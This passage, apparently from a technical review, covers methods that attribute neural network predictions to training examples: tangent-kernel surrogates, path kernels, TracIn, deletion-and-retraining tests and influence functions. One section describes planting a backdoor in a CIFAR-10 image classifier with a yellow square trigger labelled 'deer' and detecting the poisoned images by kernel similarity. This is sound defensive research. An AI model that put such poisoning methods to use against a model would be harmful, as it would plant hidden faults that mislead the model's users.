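| Features from many layers | 0.768 | −0.32 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
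| Last-layer features | 0.630 | −0.20 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

The trace kernel and the projected pseudo-kernel have the same accuracy difference, but their τ values are 0.776 and 0.407. (The value for the trace kernel on BERT-base appears as 0.78 in one of the study's tables and 0.809 in another.)

"Shared errors" is the fraction of the test inputs misclassified by the network, the surrogate or both on which the two predict the same wrong class. The trace kernel doesn't score highest on this measure for either network, and on BERT-base it scores 0.67 while the last-layer kernel scores 0.91. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the choice of kernel less clear. An analyst who mainly wants to explain mistakes might reasonably prefer a kernel other than the one with the highest τ.

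The last-layer kernel's low τ may come from how Engel and colleagues built their surrogate, since a last-layer surrogate can match its network closely, as the one Yeh and colleagues refitted did. Engel and colleagues rescaled every list of features to the same length and trained the surrogate on the true labels, and either step could account for the mismatch.

With the trace kernel, the surrogate imitated the network less closely when it was trained on the network's outputs instead of the true labels. Its τ fell from 0.776 to 0.442 on ResNet18, and to 0.50 on BERT-base. The projected pseudo-kernel improved on ResNet18, from 0.407 to 0.671, but got worse on BERT-base. Engel and colleagues suspect that a surrogate does better when it is trained on the same task as the network. A poor fit could also be the cause, and the result suggests that τ depends on the fitting procedure as well as on the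 kernel.

Agreement on ordinary test images also doesn't extend to images altered to cause errors. Engel and colleagues trained small networks to tell 1s from 7s and fitted support vector machines with the networks' tangent kernels. Small alterations of this kind misled the support vector machines far more often than the networks.

### Contributions spread over the whole training set

For the CIFAR-10 surrogates, Engel and colleagues plotted how the contributions to a logit were distributed within each class of training images. In every case they examined, the images with the largest contributions supplied little compared with the bulk of the training set. With the trace kernel, the average contribution of a class always fell between the class's lower and upper quartiles. If a few extreme images had supplied most of the total, the average would have fallen outside that range.

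Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so an image that contributes ten times its class's average still supplies only 0.2% of the class's total, and five such images supply 1%. Engel and colleagues conclude that showing the top images without the whole distribution could mislead. They also conclude that explanations by example usually rest on a misguided assumption, that a few examples account for a prediction. The effective number of contributors would measure the spread of contributions more directly than quartiles do.

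Total contributions by class can explain errors that a short list of training images would not. The network and the surrogate both mistook an inflatable boat for a frog. The training images of cats contributed strongly to the cat logit, but images from other classes subtracted enough from it to leave the frog logit highest. A list of the five strongest contributors to "frog" would not show this cancellation.

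Part of the spread in the contributions comes from cosine normalisation. Without it, a kernel value is the cosine between two gradients multiplied by both their lengths. If two training images have the same cosine with a test image but one has a gradient 20 times as long, its kernel value is 20 times as large. Normalisation makes the two values equal, and gives every image a similarity of 1 with itself. When Engel and colleagues left out normalisation, the middle half of the contributions fell in a much narrower range. They saw the same difference with the other kernels.

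The spread therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of kernel. But the trace kernel had a higher τ with normalisation than without it on both large networks, so the surrogate with the wider spread was also more faithful by that measure.

The fitting step probably spreads the contributions further. In a kernel model with the usual penalty, a coefficient depends only on the model's error on its own example. Engel and colleagues' software instead treats the kernel values as ordinary input features. By default it starts from zero coefficients and takes gradient steps, which gives

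W_ci = Σ_j s_jc κ(x_j, x_i)

where s_jc accumulates the errors on example j for class c during the fit. A badly fitted picture of a dog thus changes the coefficients of every picture that resembles it. Substituting this formula into the logit gives another exact sum, with one term for each s_jc, in which badly fitted examples would again stand out. The finding that no small group dominates holds for the contributions as Engel and colleagues define them, but not necessarily for other ways of dividing the same logit.

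### Tracing poisoned images

Engel and colleagues also tested the kernels on a network with a planted fault. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and labelled those images "deer". The trained network then classified almost any test image with a yellow square as a deer.

The surrogates matched this network less well. With the trace kernel, τ was 0.643 on clean test images and 0.569 on images with the square. The projected pseudo-kernel had the highest τ on images with the square, 0.665. The surrogate based on last-layer features mostly failed to reproduce the fault, giving the planted label 81 percentage points less often than the network did.

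To find the source of the fault, they found the five training images most similar to each test image, and flagged the test image if at least three of the five had the square. With the trace kernel, this method flagged every poisoned image, and 99.99% of the images it flagged were poisoned. The other gradient kernels did about as well.

This test used the kernel values without the coefficients, so it shows that the kernel groups together images with the same square, but not that kernel contributions identify the images responsible for a prediction. The task was also fairly easy, since every poisoned image carried the same conspicuous mark.

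The last-layer kernel failed to detect poisoned images reliably. Its reported precision is 1.65% and its reported recall is 50.61%, but with equal numbers of clean and poisoned test images, that recall implies a precision of at least about 34%. The two figures may be swapped, in which case the kernel found fewer than 2% of the poisoned images. It probably failed because the last layer places all training images labelled "deer" close together, so the nearest neighbours of a poisoned image include many genuine deer.

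Similarity lists from the ordinary ResNet18 can also suggest why it made an error. The network classified a picture of a person sitting on the nose of an aeroplane as a horse, and the most similar training images under the trace kernel included people riding horses. For other errors, the lists showed no obvious pattern. Engel and colleagues describe such readings as open to interpretation, because the surrogate doesn't base its prediction on the five nearest images.

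### A trained kernel for superconductors

In October 2026, Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026), in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, applied the method to a network that predicts the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting. The network's only input is the proportion of each chemical element. They computed the tangent kernel for 16,414 data points and used it for kernel ridge regression:

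| Model | Mean absolute error (kelvin) | Root-mean-square error (kelvin) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 2.11 | 7.20 |
| Regression with the trained kernel | 2.24 | 7.61 |
| Regression with the kernel before training | 21.7 | 31.9 |

Kaplan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kernels to feature learning. But the average temperature in the data is 17.5 kelvin, so always predicting zero would give a mean error of 17.5 kelvin, which is lower than the untrained kernel's error. The untrained kernel's regression may have been poorly tuned as well as lacking learned features, so the gap probably overstates what training added. The network and the trained kernel have nearly equal errors, which is encouraging, but like equal test accuracies, this doesn't show that the two models agree on individual materials.

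Kaplan and colleagues note that the kernel also gives approximate influence scores, which are again the label weight times the training error. They use the kernel to define a distance between materials and look at which ones are close together, but they don't compute influence scores for individual predictions.

Grouping the materials by this distance gave eight clusters. Some matched known families, such as the copper-based and iron-based superconductors, while others were hard to name. The most striking neighbours, though only one selected pair, are CeCoIn₅ and YbRh₂Si₂, which have no elements in common. Both are heavy-fermion materials, in which electrons behave as if they were far heavier than usual, and the network was not given that information. Materials very close to a copper-based superconductor still differed from it by about 20 kelvin in transition temperature, so a short distance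 indicates a related material but not a similar transition temperature. Physicists looking for materials to investigate may find this relatedness more useful than a similar temperature.

### Language models

BERT-base, with about 110 million parameters, appears to be the largest language model for which anyone has fitted a surrogate like Engel and colleagues' and measured the surrogate's faithfulness. The training set for the task had 9,515 sentences. Other work has applied parts of the theory to larger models.

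Fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a pretrained model to a new task, is the most promising case for the lazy regime, because the parameters often stay near their starting values. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty on the distance from the pretrained parameters to keep them close. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, and compared the fine-tuned model with its first-order approximation. The strongest penalty reduced the gap between their outputs from 2.79 to 1.71, but accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.3%. Weaker penalties preserved accuracy, but most left a larger gap than no penalty did. The researchers computed the kernel on only 32 examples, and used it to forecast how well fine-tuning would go rather than to explain predictions.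 *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) extends the check for lazy behaviour to LLaMA-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

Researchers also use the kernel to avoid retraining. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) uses it to study Data Shapley values, which credit each training example with its average effect when added to different subsets of the data. Kernel regression gives an approximate formula for the prediction from each subset, so researchers don't have to train a network on each one.

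Lin used the empirical kernel to look for the features behind a model's similarities. Using 1,024 short passages and the 270-million-parameter model Gemma-3-270M, Lin computed the kernel's leading eigenvectors, each of which gives every passage a score. For 13 of 14 grammatical properties of the predicted next word, such as whether it was a noun, these scores identified the property better than a standard analysis of the model's activations did. This kind of work could help a user understand why two examples count as similar. The evidence so far is correlational, as Lin did not test whether changing the directions given by these eigenvectors changes the model's behaviour.

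The largest scale that gradient comparisons have reached is a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, in Li, Le and colleagues (2026), *LoRIF*. The method stores a compressed gradient for each example and scores a test input with

g_testᵀ (GᵀG + λI)⁻¹ g_i

where G stacks the stored gradients. This has the same form as the label weight of a kernel model. But the gradients are those of the loss, not of the logits, so the scores don't add up to a prediction, and computing them requires a target answer for the test input. Engel and colleagues' kernel needs no such answer.

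Storing and loading the gradients are the main obstacles at this scale. Each layer's gradient is a matrix, which Li and colleagues store as the product of two much thinner matrices. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses this format to trace a loss of safety back to training data, storing 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. On the small GPT-2 model, the full method cut the time to score 1,000 queries against 233,000 examples from 211 seconds to 7.

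These similarities may reflect the format of an answer more than the subject of the question. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and structured text. They compared loss gradients in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. After correction for noise, the gradients of datasets on different subjects with the same type of answer had a cosine of about 0.4, while those of the same questions with different types of answer had a cosine of about 0.

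Kim and colleagues found the same tendency in LESS, a widely used method that selects fine-tuning data by gradient similarity. When the target was a multiple-choice test, LESS selected examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the available data. The effect may be weaker in kernels built from logits, because loss gradients also include the error on the answer. An analyst can check for this tendency by rewriting a few training examples in another format and seeing whether their kernel values with the test input drop sharply.

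## Following contributions through the whole of training

A surrogate built from a trained network's gradients compares inputs using the network at a single point in training. But the network's output developed over thousands of small steps, each computed from particular training examples. An analyst with a record of training can add up the changes due to each example. This divides the network's own output among the training examples, without a surrogate model.

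In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) used this idea to argue for the claim in the title and to conclude that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples. The formula behind these claims is correct for very small training steps, but that does not settle whether a network is a kernel machine.

### From the chain rule to a sum over examples

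At time t during training, let f_t(x) be the network's output, k_t(x, x') its tangent kernel, and L'_i(t) the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the output. When the loss is half the squared error, L'_i(t) is f_t(x_i) − y_i.

The first-order formula for one training step becomes exact when the steps are infinitesimally small. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on example i is L'_i(t) ∇f_t(x_i), so the parameters w follow a smooth path:

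dw/dt = −Σ L'_i(t) ∇f_t(x_i)

By the chain rule again, the output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f_t(x) · dw/dt, which is

df_t(x)/dt = −Σ L'_i(t) k_t(x, x_i)

Adding up these changes from the start of training to its end at time T gives

f_T(x) = f_0(x) − Σ ∫ L'_i(t) k_t(x, x_i) dt

The final output is the initial output plus one term for each training example. An example's term grows fastest while the network fits that example badly and the example's gradient aligns closely with x's gradient. The formula does not require the kernel to stay fixed, so it also holds outside the lazy regime.

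If the kernel stays fixed, the formula reduces to the kernel regression of the lazy regime. With squared error, the coefficient of example i is then the error on that example accumulated over training, so examples that the network learns slowly tend to have large coefficients.

A penalty on the size of the weights adds one more term that doesn't come from any training example. Domingos groups it with the initial output, and an explanation should list it separately, as with the constant in a kernel model.

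The superposition claim comes from adding up the first equation instead of the second:

w_T = w_0 − Σ ∫ L'_i(t) ∇f_t(x_i) dt

The final weights are the initial weights plus one vector per training example. Domingos points out that the storage and time needed for a prediction therefore don't grow with the number of examples, although they do in most kernel models. This compression is a problem for explanation because many different sets of vectors have the same sum, so no one can recover the separate contributions from the final weights alone.

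### Why the result is not an ordinary kernel machine

To give the formula the shape of a kernel model, Domingos adds up the tangent kernel over training, which defines the path kernel:

P(x, x') = ∫ k_t(x, x') dt

Multiplying and dividing each term by the path kernel then gives

f_T(x) = f_0(x) + Σ a_i(x) P(x, x_i)

where a_i(x) is the average of −L'_i(t) over training, weighted by k_t(x, x_i). In an ordinary kernel model each coefficient is a fixed number, but here it depends on x, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark.

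A small example shows why this matters. Suppose training lasts two units of time, and −L'_i for one training example is 1 during the first unit and 0.1 during the second. Three test inputs have different tangent kernel values with that example:

| Test input | Tangent kernel, first unit | Tangent kernel, second unit | Path kernel | Contribution | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
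| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 | undefined |

Inputs A and B have the same path kernel value with the training example, but the example's contribution to A is ten times as large. For input C, the path kernel value is zero but the contribution is not, so no coefficient exists. A heatmap of path kernel values could therefore badly mislead readers about contributions.

The multiplication and division would also work with a Gaussian kernel in place of the path kernel, or with any other function that is never zero. If the coefficients can depend on x, almost any sum over training examples can be written in this form.

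The starting term also depends on x. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, object to both features and find the coefficients' dependence hard to interpret. They prefer to stop the derivation one line earlier, at the integral, where the factor L'_i(t) is the same for every test input. They note that the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine. A trained network is therefore its initial function plus the accumulated output of a long series of kernel machines, each with its own kernel.

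They nevertheless accept much of what Domingos concludes. In their main experiment, a network learned to fill in the outlines of 10,000 shapes and reached an overlap of 99.80% with the correct answers. On a shape more intricate than any in its training data, the overlap fell to 51%. They think this supports the view that networks only interpolate between known examples.

The formula doesn't establish that, however. In a one-dimensional version of the task, Courtois and colleagues trained a network with a specially designed structure on rows containing 10 marked pixels, and its error on rows with 20 was about 10⁻⁷. One can write either network's output as a sum of contributions from its training examples, so the fact that such a sum exists cannot explain why one extrapolated and the other failed.

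Domingos also argues that the result casts doubt on the idea that deep networks discover new representations, since their features are the gradients of a function fixed in advance. The architecture is fixed in advance, but the gradients also depend on the current parameters, which depend on the training labels, so no one can compute the path kernel before training the network. Feature learning still appears in the formula as the change in k_t over time.

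The sum of integrals is the part of the claim that still holds. Each integral has the same units as the output, and the integrals plus the initial output equal the prediction. The analyst chooses no penalty, length scale or surrogate. The sum is also more flexible than the one for kernel classifiers, which exists only for logits. The chain rule applies to any smooth function of the parameters, so an analyst can divide up the change in a probability in the same way.

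These terms describe a single training run and don't measure the effect of deleting an example. Without example i, the network would have followed a different path, with different errors on all the other examples.

### One training step in numbers

Real training takes steps of finite size, and the kernel changes during each one. The effect is visible in the two-parameter network f(x) = uvx, with u and v both starting at 0.5. The network is trained on a single example with input 1 and label 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.5.

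At the start, the output at x = 1 is 0.25, so L' is −0.75. The gradient with respect to (u, v) is (0.5, 0.5), and the kernel value is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The kernel formula for one step predicts

0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4375

The actual step adds 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.1875 to each parameter, which makes both 0.6875 and the true output 0.6875² = 0.4727. The formula misses 0.035, or about 16% of the change, because the kernel grew from 0.50 to 0.95 during the step.

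Smaller steps reduce the gap. With ten steps of 0.05, the true output is 0.4758 and the sum of the ten kernel terms is 0.4722, so the gap is about a tenth as large. This agrees with Courtois and colleagues' proof that, for smooth networks, the total error is at most of the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. They also show that the error is zero for linear regression, where the kernel never changes.

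### Averaging the test gradient along each step

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, remove the gap altogether. During a step, the parameters move along a straight line in a direction set by the training gradients at the start of the step, so those gradients should stay fixed. The test input's gradient changes as the parameters move, so it should be averaged along the line.

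In the two-parameter network, the test gradient goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6875, 0.6875), and its average is (0.59375, 0.59375). Its inner product with the fixed training gradient is 0.59375, and the prediction becomes

0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.59375 = 0.4727

This matches the true output exactly. Averaging the ordinary tangent kernel along the step would give 0.517, which is too high. That average lets both gradients change, but the training gradient at the end of the step did not affect how the parameters moved.

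For a whole training run, the analyst does this for every step and adds up the results. This divides the output exactly, apart from numerical error in computing the averages. Bell and colleagues call the function used for this division the exact path kernel.

Making the result a kernel machine in the strict sense, with coefficients and a constant that don't depend on x, requires three further conditions.

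The first is that the network gives the same output for every input before training. Bell and colleagues ensure this by setting the last layer's weights to zero. Most networks don't start this way, and a fine-tuned network can't, because it starts from the pretrained model.

The loss derivative must also stay constant throughout training. With squared error it changes at every step, which leaves a separate kernel machine for each step. With cross-entropy, Bell and colleagues keep it constant by treating the logarithms of the class probabilities as the network's outputs. The loss is then minus the output for the correct class, so its derivative is always −1 for that class and 0 for the others. Training examples can still differ in influence, because the factor that shrinks as the network learns an example is now in the kernel, through the gradient of the log-probability, instead of in the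 coefficient.

Finally, a kernel must be symmetric, but this construction averages the gradients of test inputs and not of training inputs. Bell and colleagues restore symmetry by marking each input as training or test. A training image and an identical test image then count as different points, and their kernel values can differ. This satisfies the definition but fits poorly with the idea of a kernel as a measure of similarity. An analyst who only wants contributions can ignore all three conditions, because the step-by-step sum is exact without them.

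Bell and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 points from three clusters in 100 dimensions. With 100 evaluations of the test gradient per step, the sum reproduced the network's outputs to within machine precision. They used 200 evaluations per step for a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. With a single evaluation per step, which is the ordinary kernel formula, the sum did not match the network's predictions. So the finite size of the steps can matter in practice, at least under full-batch gradient descent.

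The contributions in the cluster experiment didn't follow distance from the test input. Some training points near the class boundaries had slightly more weight than others in their class, but most of the total came from broad changes that many points shared. This result, obtained without a surrogate, fits Engel and colleagues' finding that contributions in image classifiers spread over the whole training set. The network also made confident predictions far from all the training data, where a Gaussian kernel's contributions would have been close to zero.

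### TracIn: a few checkpoints instead of every step

Few developers save the parameters at every step. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which works with the few checkpoints that many training runs save anyway. TracIn divides the change in the test input's loss, rather than the change in the model's output, among the training examples.

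The idealised version assumes that each step uses a single training example. An example's score is the total fall in the test loss over the steps that used it, so the scores add up exactly to the total fall over training. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the one-example assumption unrealistic because training that way would be far too slow.

For a mini-batch, a small group of examples used together in one step, no obvious rule divides the exact change in loss among the members. Garima and colleagues therefore use a first-order approximation, which does split. When example i is in a batch of b examples, it receives

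(η/b) ∇ℓ(test) · ∇ℓ(i)

where η is the step size and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the total of these terms for each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in the test loss.

For a network with one output, the product of gradients equals L'_test L'_i k_t(x, x_i), which is the kernel formula's term multiplied by the test input's loss derivative. TracIn therefore needs a label for the test input, and its scores, like those of influence functions, shrink towards zero when the network is confident and correct.

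The practical version, TracInCP, replaces the sum over steps with a sum over checkpoints:

score of i = Σ η_c ∇ℓ_c(test) · ∇ℓ_c(i)

where η_c is the step size in use before checkpoint c. The formula assumes that training visits each example exactly once between checkpoints, and it uses the parameters at the first checkpoint after the visit in place of those at the visit itself. In the two-parameter network, with the training example also serving as the test input, the loss falls by 0.142. The first-order approximation gives 0.141, and the checkpoint after the step gives 0.131.

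Longer gaps between checkpoints miss more of the training. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Garima and colleagues used nine checkpoints, 30 passes through the data apart. Each example was visited about 30 times between checkpoints but the formula counted only one visit, so the scores could not add up to the fall in loss. The scores also omit the order in which examples appeared. Garima and colleagues regard this as a possible advantage, since the order would differ in another run. It is an advantage for someone studying the dataset, but not for someone explaining one particular network.

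The choice of checkpoints affects the result. In the digits network, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training correlated better with the step-by-step scores than those from the final checkpoint. By the end of training the loss has levelled off and its gradients are small, so Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly. On CIFAR-10, they looked for wrong labels by ranking training images by each image's score on itself. An early checkpoint revealed more mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one revealed more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned the classes at different times.

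TracIn treats near-duplicates more sensibly than deletion does, because every copy gets credit for the steps it took part in. But examples with unusually large gradients can receive inflated scores. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats this criticism from earlier work. TracInCP can also score an example that was never in the training data. Garima and colleagues interpret such a score as the effect the example would have had at the checkpoints used, so a high score alone does not prove that an example influenced the network.

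*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, still presents TracIn as the standard way to estimate influence from the course of training. According to the survey, using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

### Mini-batches, momentum and Adam

The original formula assumes every step uses all the training data, but most networks learn from random mini-batches. Most developers also use an optimiser that modifies the gradient. Momentum carries over part of earlier steps, RMSprop rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, and Adam does both. Domingos extended the formula to mini-batches by counting an example only at the steps that use it, and left other optimisers as an open problem.

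*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, March 2026) gives formulas for all four methods. It replaces the random sequence of training steps with a continuous random process whose averages stay close to those of the actual sequence. For plain mini-batch training, the expected output is the initial output minus the expected value of the same integral as before, with an error of order η, the learning rate.

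The other optimisers change how the formula compares gradients. Under momentum, the kernel pairs a training gradient from an earlier time s with the output's gradient at a later time t, and the weight on the pair decays exponentially as the gap grows. RMSprop and Adam give less weight to parameters whose gradients have recently been large. For Adam the error is of the order of √η, so dividing η by 100 divides the error by only about 10.

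The momentum formula needs correction before anyone uses it for calculations. When momentum is zero, it should reduce to the formula for plain mini-batch training, but its integral is only about η times as large as it should be. Dividing the integral by η restores the agreement. The Adam result assumes that Adam's two decay settings approach 1 as the learning rate shrinks, whereas developers usually keep them fixed.

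A more basic limitation is that these results describe expected outputs, averaged over all the random choices of mini-batches. Someone explaining a deployed network has only one training run, so the sum over the steps actually taken is more relevant. Bell and colleagues' exact version also covers mini-batches and optimisers that combine past gradients, if the analyst records which examples each step used.

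Guo and colleagues showed experimentally how the tangent kernel changes during training. In one experiment, they trained a network to separate points on a circle from points inside it. The 100 training points nearest to a given location by ordinary distance were mostly a mixture of both classes, but by the end of training the 100 most similar under the kernel nearly all had the same class. In a test with ten images per class from two standard image datasets, the kernel similarities were mixed at the start and sharpened into blocks that matched the classes.

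These results are good evidence of feature learning, but they don't test the formulas, because none of the experiments compares the sum of the contributions with the network's output. The image networks also used rectified linear units, and the proofs don't fully cover their abrupt changes of slope.

A second paper, *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, June 2026), works out the part of the error that is proportional to η, for gradient descent with and without mini-batches and for momentum. One new term has the same form as the original and divides among the training examples in the same way, but it compares gradients through the Hessian of the loss, so directions in which the loss curves sharply count for more.

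Mini-batches add another term, which combines the curvature of the network's output with the random variation between batches. For batches much smaller than the training set, halving the batch size roughly doubles this term. It depends on how far each example's gradient lies from the average gradient, so it isn't a kernel contribution of any single example. If the term is large, an explanation should report it separately. With these additions, the error in the expected output falls to the order of η².

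(Path kernels also have uses outside explanation. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) builds one from loss gradients to bound a network's error on new data.)

### What each version costs

Garima and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run gives a realistic scale: 50,000 training images and 270 passes in batches of 1,000, which makes 13,500 steps. Suppose the network has a million parameters at 4 bytes each. Explaining one logit for one test input then takes roughly the following:

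| Method | Saved copies of the parameters | Storage for the copies | Training gradients | Test gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel formula at every step | 13,500 | 54 GB | 13.5 million | 13,500 |
| Exact path kernel, 200 evaluations per step | 13,500 | 54 GB | 13.5 million | 2.7 million |
| TracInCP, nine checkpoints | 9 | 36 MB | 450,000 | 9 |

TracInCP explains the loss rather than the logit. For a network with a billion parameters, storage for the copies rises to 54 terabytes for the first two methods and 36 gigabytes for TracInCP.

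The counts assume one gradient per training image per visit. That is enough to compute contributions, because the gradient of an image's loss combines its effects through all the classes. Computing the exact path kernel takes a separate gradient for each class. The full-batch training in Bell and colleagues' experiments takes even more computation, because every training example is used in every step. Courtois and colleagues could not compute even the tangent kernel for their two-dimensional shape task and used a one-dimensional version instead.

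The training gradients can be stored and reused for other test inputs, but they take up far more space than the parameters. The 450,000 gradients for TracInCP would fill 1.8 terabytes. Garima and colleagues save space by using only the last layer or by compressing the gradients with random projections. At 10,240 numbers per gradient, the size Engel and colleagues used, the total falls to about 18 gigabytes.

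The formulas for expected outputs repeat the computation of the step-by-step method for each training run in the average. For a single run, momentum adds little computation, because the analyst can work backwards from the last step, keeping a decaying sum of the test gradients, and take one inner product per training gradient. For Adam, the record must also include each parameter's rescaling at each step, which roughly doubles the storage.

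An analyst who knows the test inputs before training starts can avoid most of the storage by computing the training examples' contributions to those predictions as training proceeds. This suits a fixed set of audit cases but not questions about predictions that arise once the network is in use, for which TracIn is usually the only practical choice.

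## Testing whether the highlighted examples matter

An analyst can check an explanation by training examples either by adding up the contributions and comparing the total with the model's output, or by removing the highlighted examples, retraining the model and seeing whether the output changes. Most of the methods described so far are designed to produce a correct total, but most readers take an explanation as a statement about what would change without the highlighted examples.

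Contributions can add up to the prediction without showing which training examples matter. For example, assigning f(x)/n to each of the n training examples gives the correct total for any prediction but doesn't distinguish between the examples. More sensible splits can also fail the retraining test, because the other coefficients adjust when an example is removed. That is why removing the earlier near-duplicate with a kernel contribution of −1.8 changed the prediction by only 0.051. In a neural network, retraining also changes the features, and therefore the kernel. Explanations drawn from a surrogate model can also fail because the surrogate can match the trained network closely but respond differently to a change in the data.

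### The retraining test

The test has four steps:

1. Rank the training examples by their scores for one test input.
2. Delete the top k and retrain the model from scratch, several times with different random seeds.
3. Average the output at the test input over these runs, and compare it with the average over runs on the full training set.
4. Do the same for k examples chosen at random, and repeat everything for several values of k and many test inputs.

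Two networks trained on identical data with different seeds give different outputs because they start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order. Suppose a logit varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, and deleting one example shifts its average by 0.1. The analyst needs 800 runs with the example and 800 without it for that shift to be twice its standard error.

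Li and colleagues removed 50 training examples, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 text sequences and repeated this with 50 seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Pairing the runs within each seed reduced the noise, because they all started from the same weights and used the same batches, apart from the missing example.

Deleting a single training example does have an effect, but noise usually hides it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) examined a small network trained on data about concrete. The outputs varied so much between runs that the predicted and measured effects were almost uncorrelated. The predicted shifts appeared only in averages over a very large number of runs.

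The effects of larger changes to the training set are easier to predict. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, scored training examples for a digit classifier with 110,000 parameters. Their scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the outputs of networks trained on different random subsets, but only 0.02 with the effects of single deletions. These results matched or exceeded those of the best rival methods. Noise in the measured effects may explain much of the low correlation for single deletions. Even so, a claim that one particular example changed a network's output needs far more evidence than a high score.

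Random deletion shows how much of a change comes from having less data. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, a 2026 paper on image generators, reports that regenerated pictures were nearly indistinguishable from the originals after random deletions, but visibly changed in composition, style or content after deletions chosen by attribution scores.

### Deletion experiments with kernel explanations

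Tsai and colleagues also compared kernel explanations by deleting training examples and retraining. They used two image datasets and two text datasets, each reduced to two classes with about 6,000 training examples per class. The three-layer networks had about 95,000 parameters for images and 1.6 million for text.

For each test input, the researchers deleted the training examples that a method ranked as counting most strongly against the prediction, in steps of 2% of the training set, up to 10%. If the ranking is right, the prediction score should rise after retraining. They averaged the rise over the deletion levels, ten test inputs per network, and 50 networks for images or 200 for text.

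In their first comparison, Tsai and colleagues kept the kernel fixed, using the trained network's tangent kernel, and varied the coefficients. Coefficients from a fitted surrogate gave an average rise of 1.88 on handwritten digits and 2.27 on CIFAR-10. Using the network's own final training errors gave 2.41 and 2.81. Adding up each example's errors over all of training gave the best results, 3.52 and 3.26. They suggest that errors become less informative once the loss has levelled off.

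The next table compares kernels, all with these accumulated coefficients, and then three existing methods:

| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Toxic comments | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Tangent kernel before training | 3.18 | 1.35 | 0.63 | 1.81 |
| Tangent kernel after training | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Last-layer kernel | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
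| Influence-function kernel | 3.66 | 3.46 | 0.42 (last layer only) | 0.92 (last layer only) |
| Representer points | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Influence functions | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 (last layer only) | 0.75 (last layer only) |
| TracInCP | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |

The trained tangent kernel did well on all four datasets. Computing it requires no saved checkpoints, although the training errors still have to be recorded. Its advantage over the untrained kernel was largest on CIFAR-10 and the toxic comments, which suggests that the similarities the network learned matter for what happens when training examples are deleted.

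The weakest results come from last-layer methods on text. On toxic comments, representer points and influence functions were barely better than random deletion. Tsai and colleagues attribute the failure of influence functions to using only the last layer, which fits Yeh and colleagues' finding that last-layer gradients are less informative about text classifiers. But on the same comments, the plain last-layer kernel scored 1.34 with accumulated coefficients, while representer points, which use the same kernel with coefficients from a surrogate, scored 0.37, so the coefficients explain much of the weakness. Adding the influence-function correction to the last layer lowered the score from 1.34 to 0.42.

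Random deletion may be too weak a control here. In a two-class problem, the examples that count against a prediction probably come mostly from the other class. Deleting 1,200 of them removes a fifth of that class, which could raise the prediction no matter which members were deleted, whereas random deletion takes equally from both classes. Deleting random members of the other class would be a stricter comparison. This objection applies less to the differences between methods.

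### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how deleting a training example would change a model's prediction, without retraining the model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the derivation.

Suppose the parameters minimise the average loss over n training examples. If the weight on example i's loss ℓ_i rises by a small amount ε, the minimum moves. Setting the new gradient to zero and differentiating with respect to ε shows that the parameters change at the rate −H⁻¹∇ℓ_i, where H is the Hessian of the average loss. Deleting the example corresponds to ε = −1/n. To first order, the deletion effect on the output at x is therefore

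f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x) ≈ −(1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

For a network with one output, ∇ℓ_i is the loss derivative L'_i multiplied by ∇f(x_i). The estimate becomes

(−L'_i / n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(x_i)

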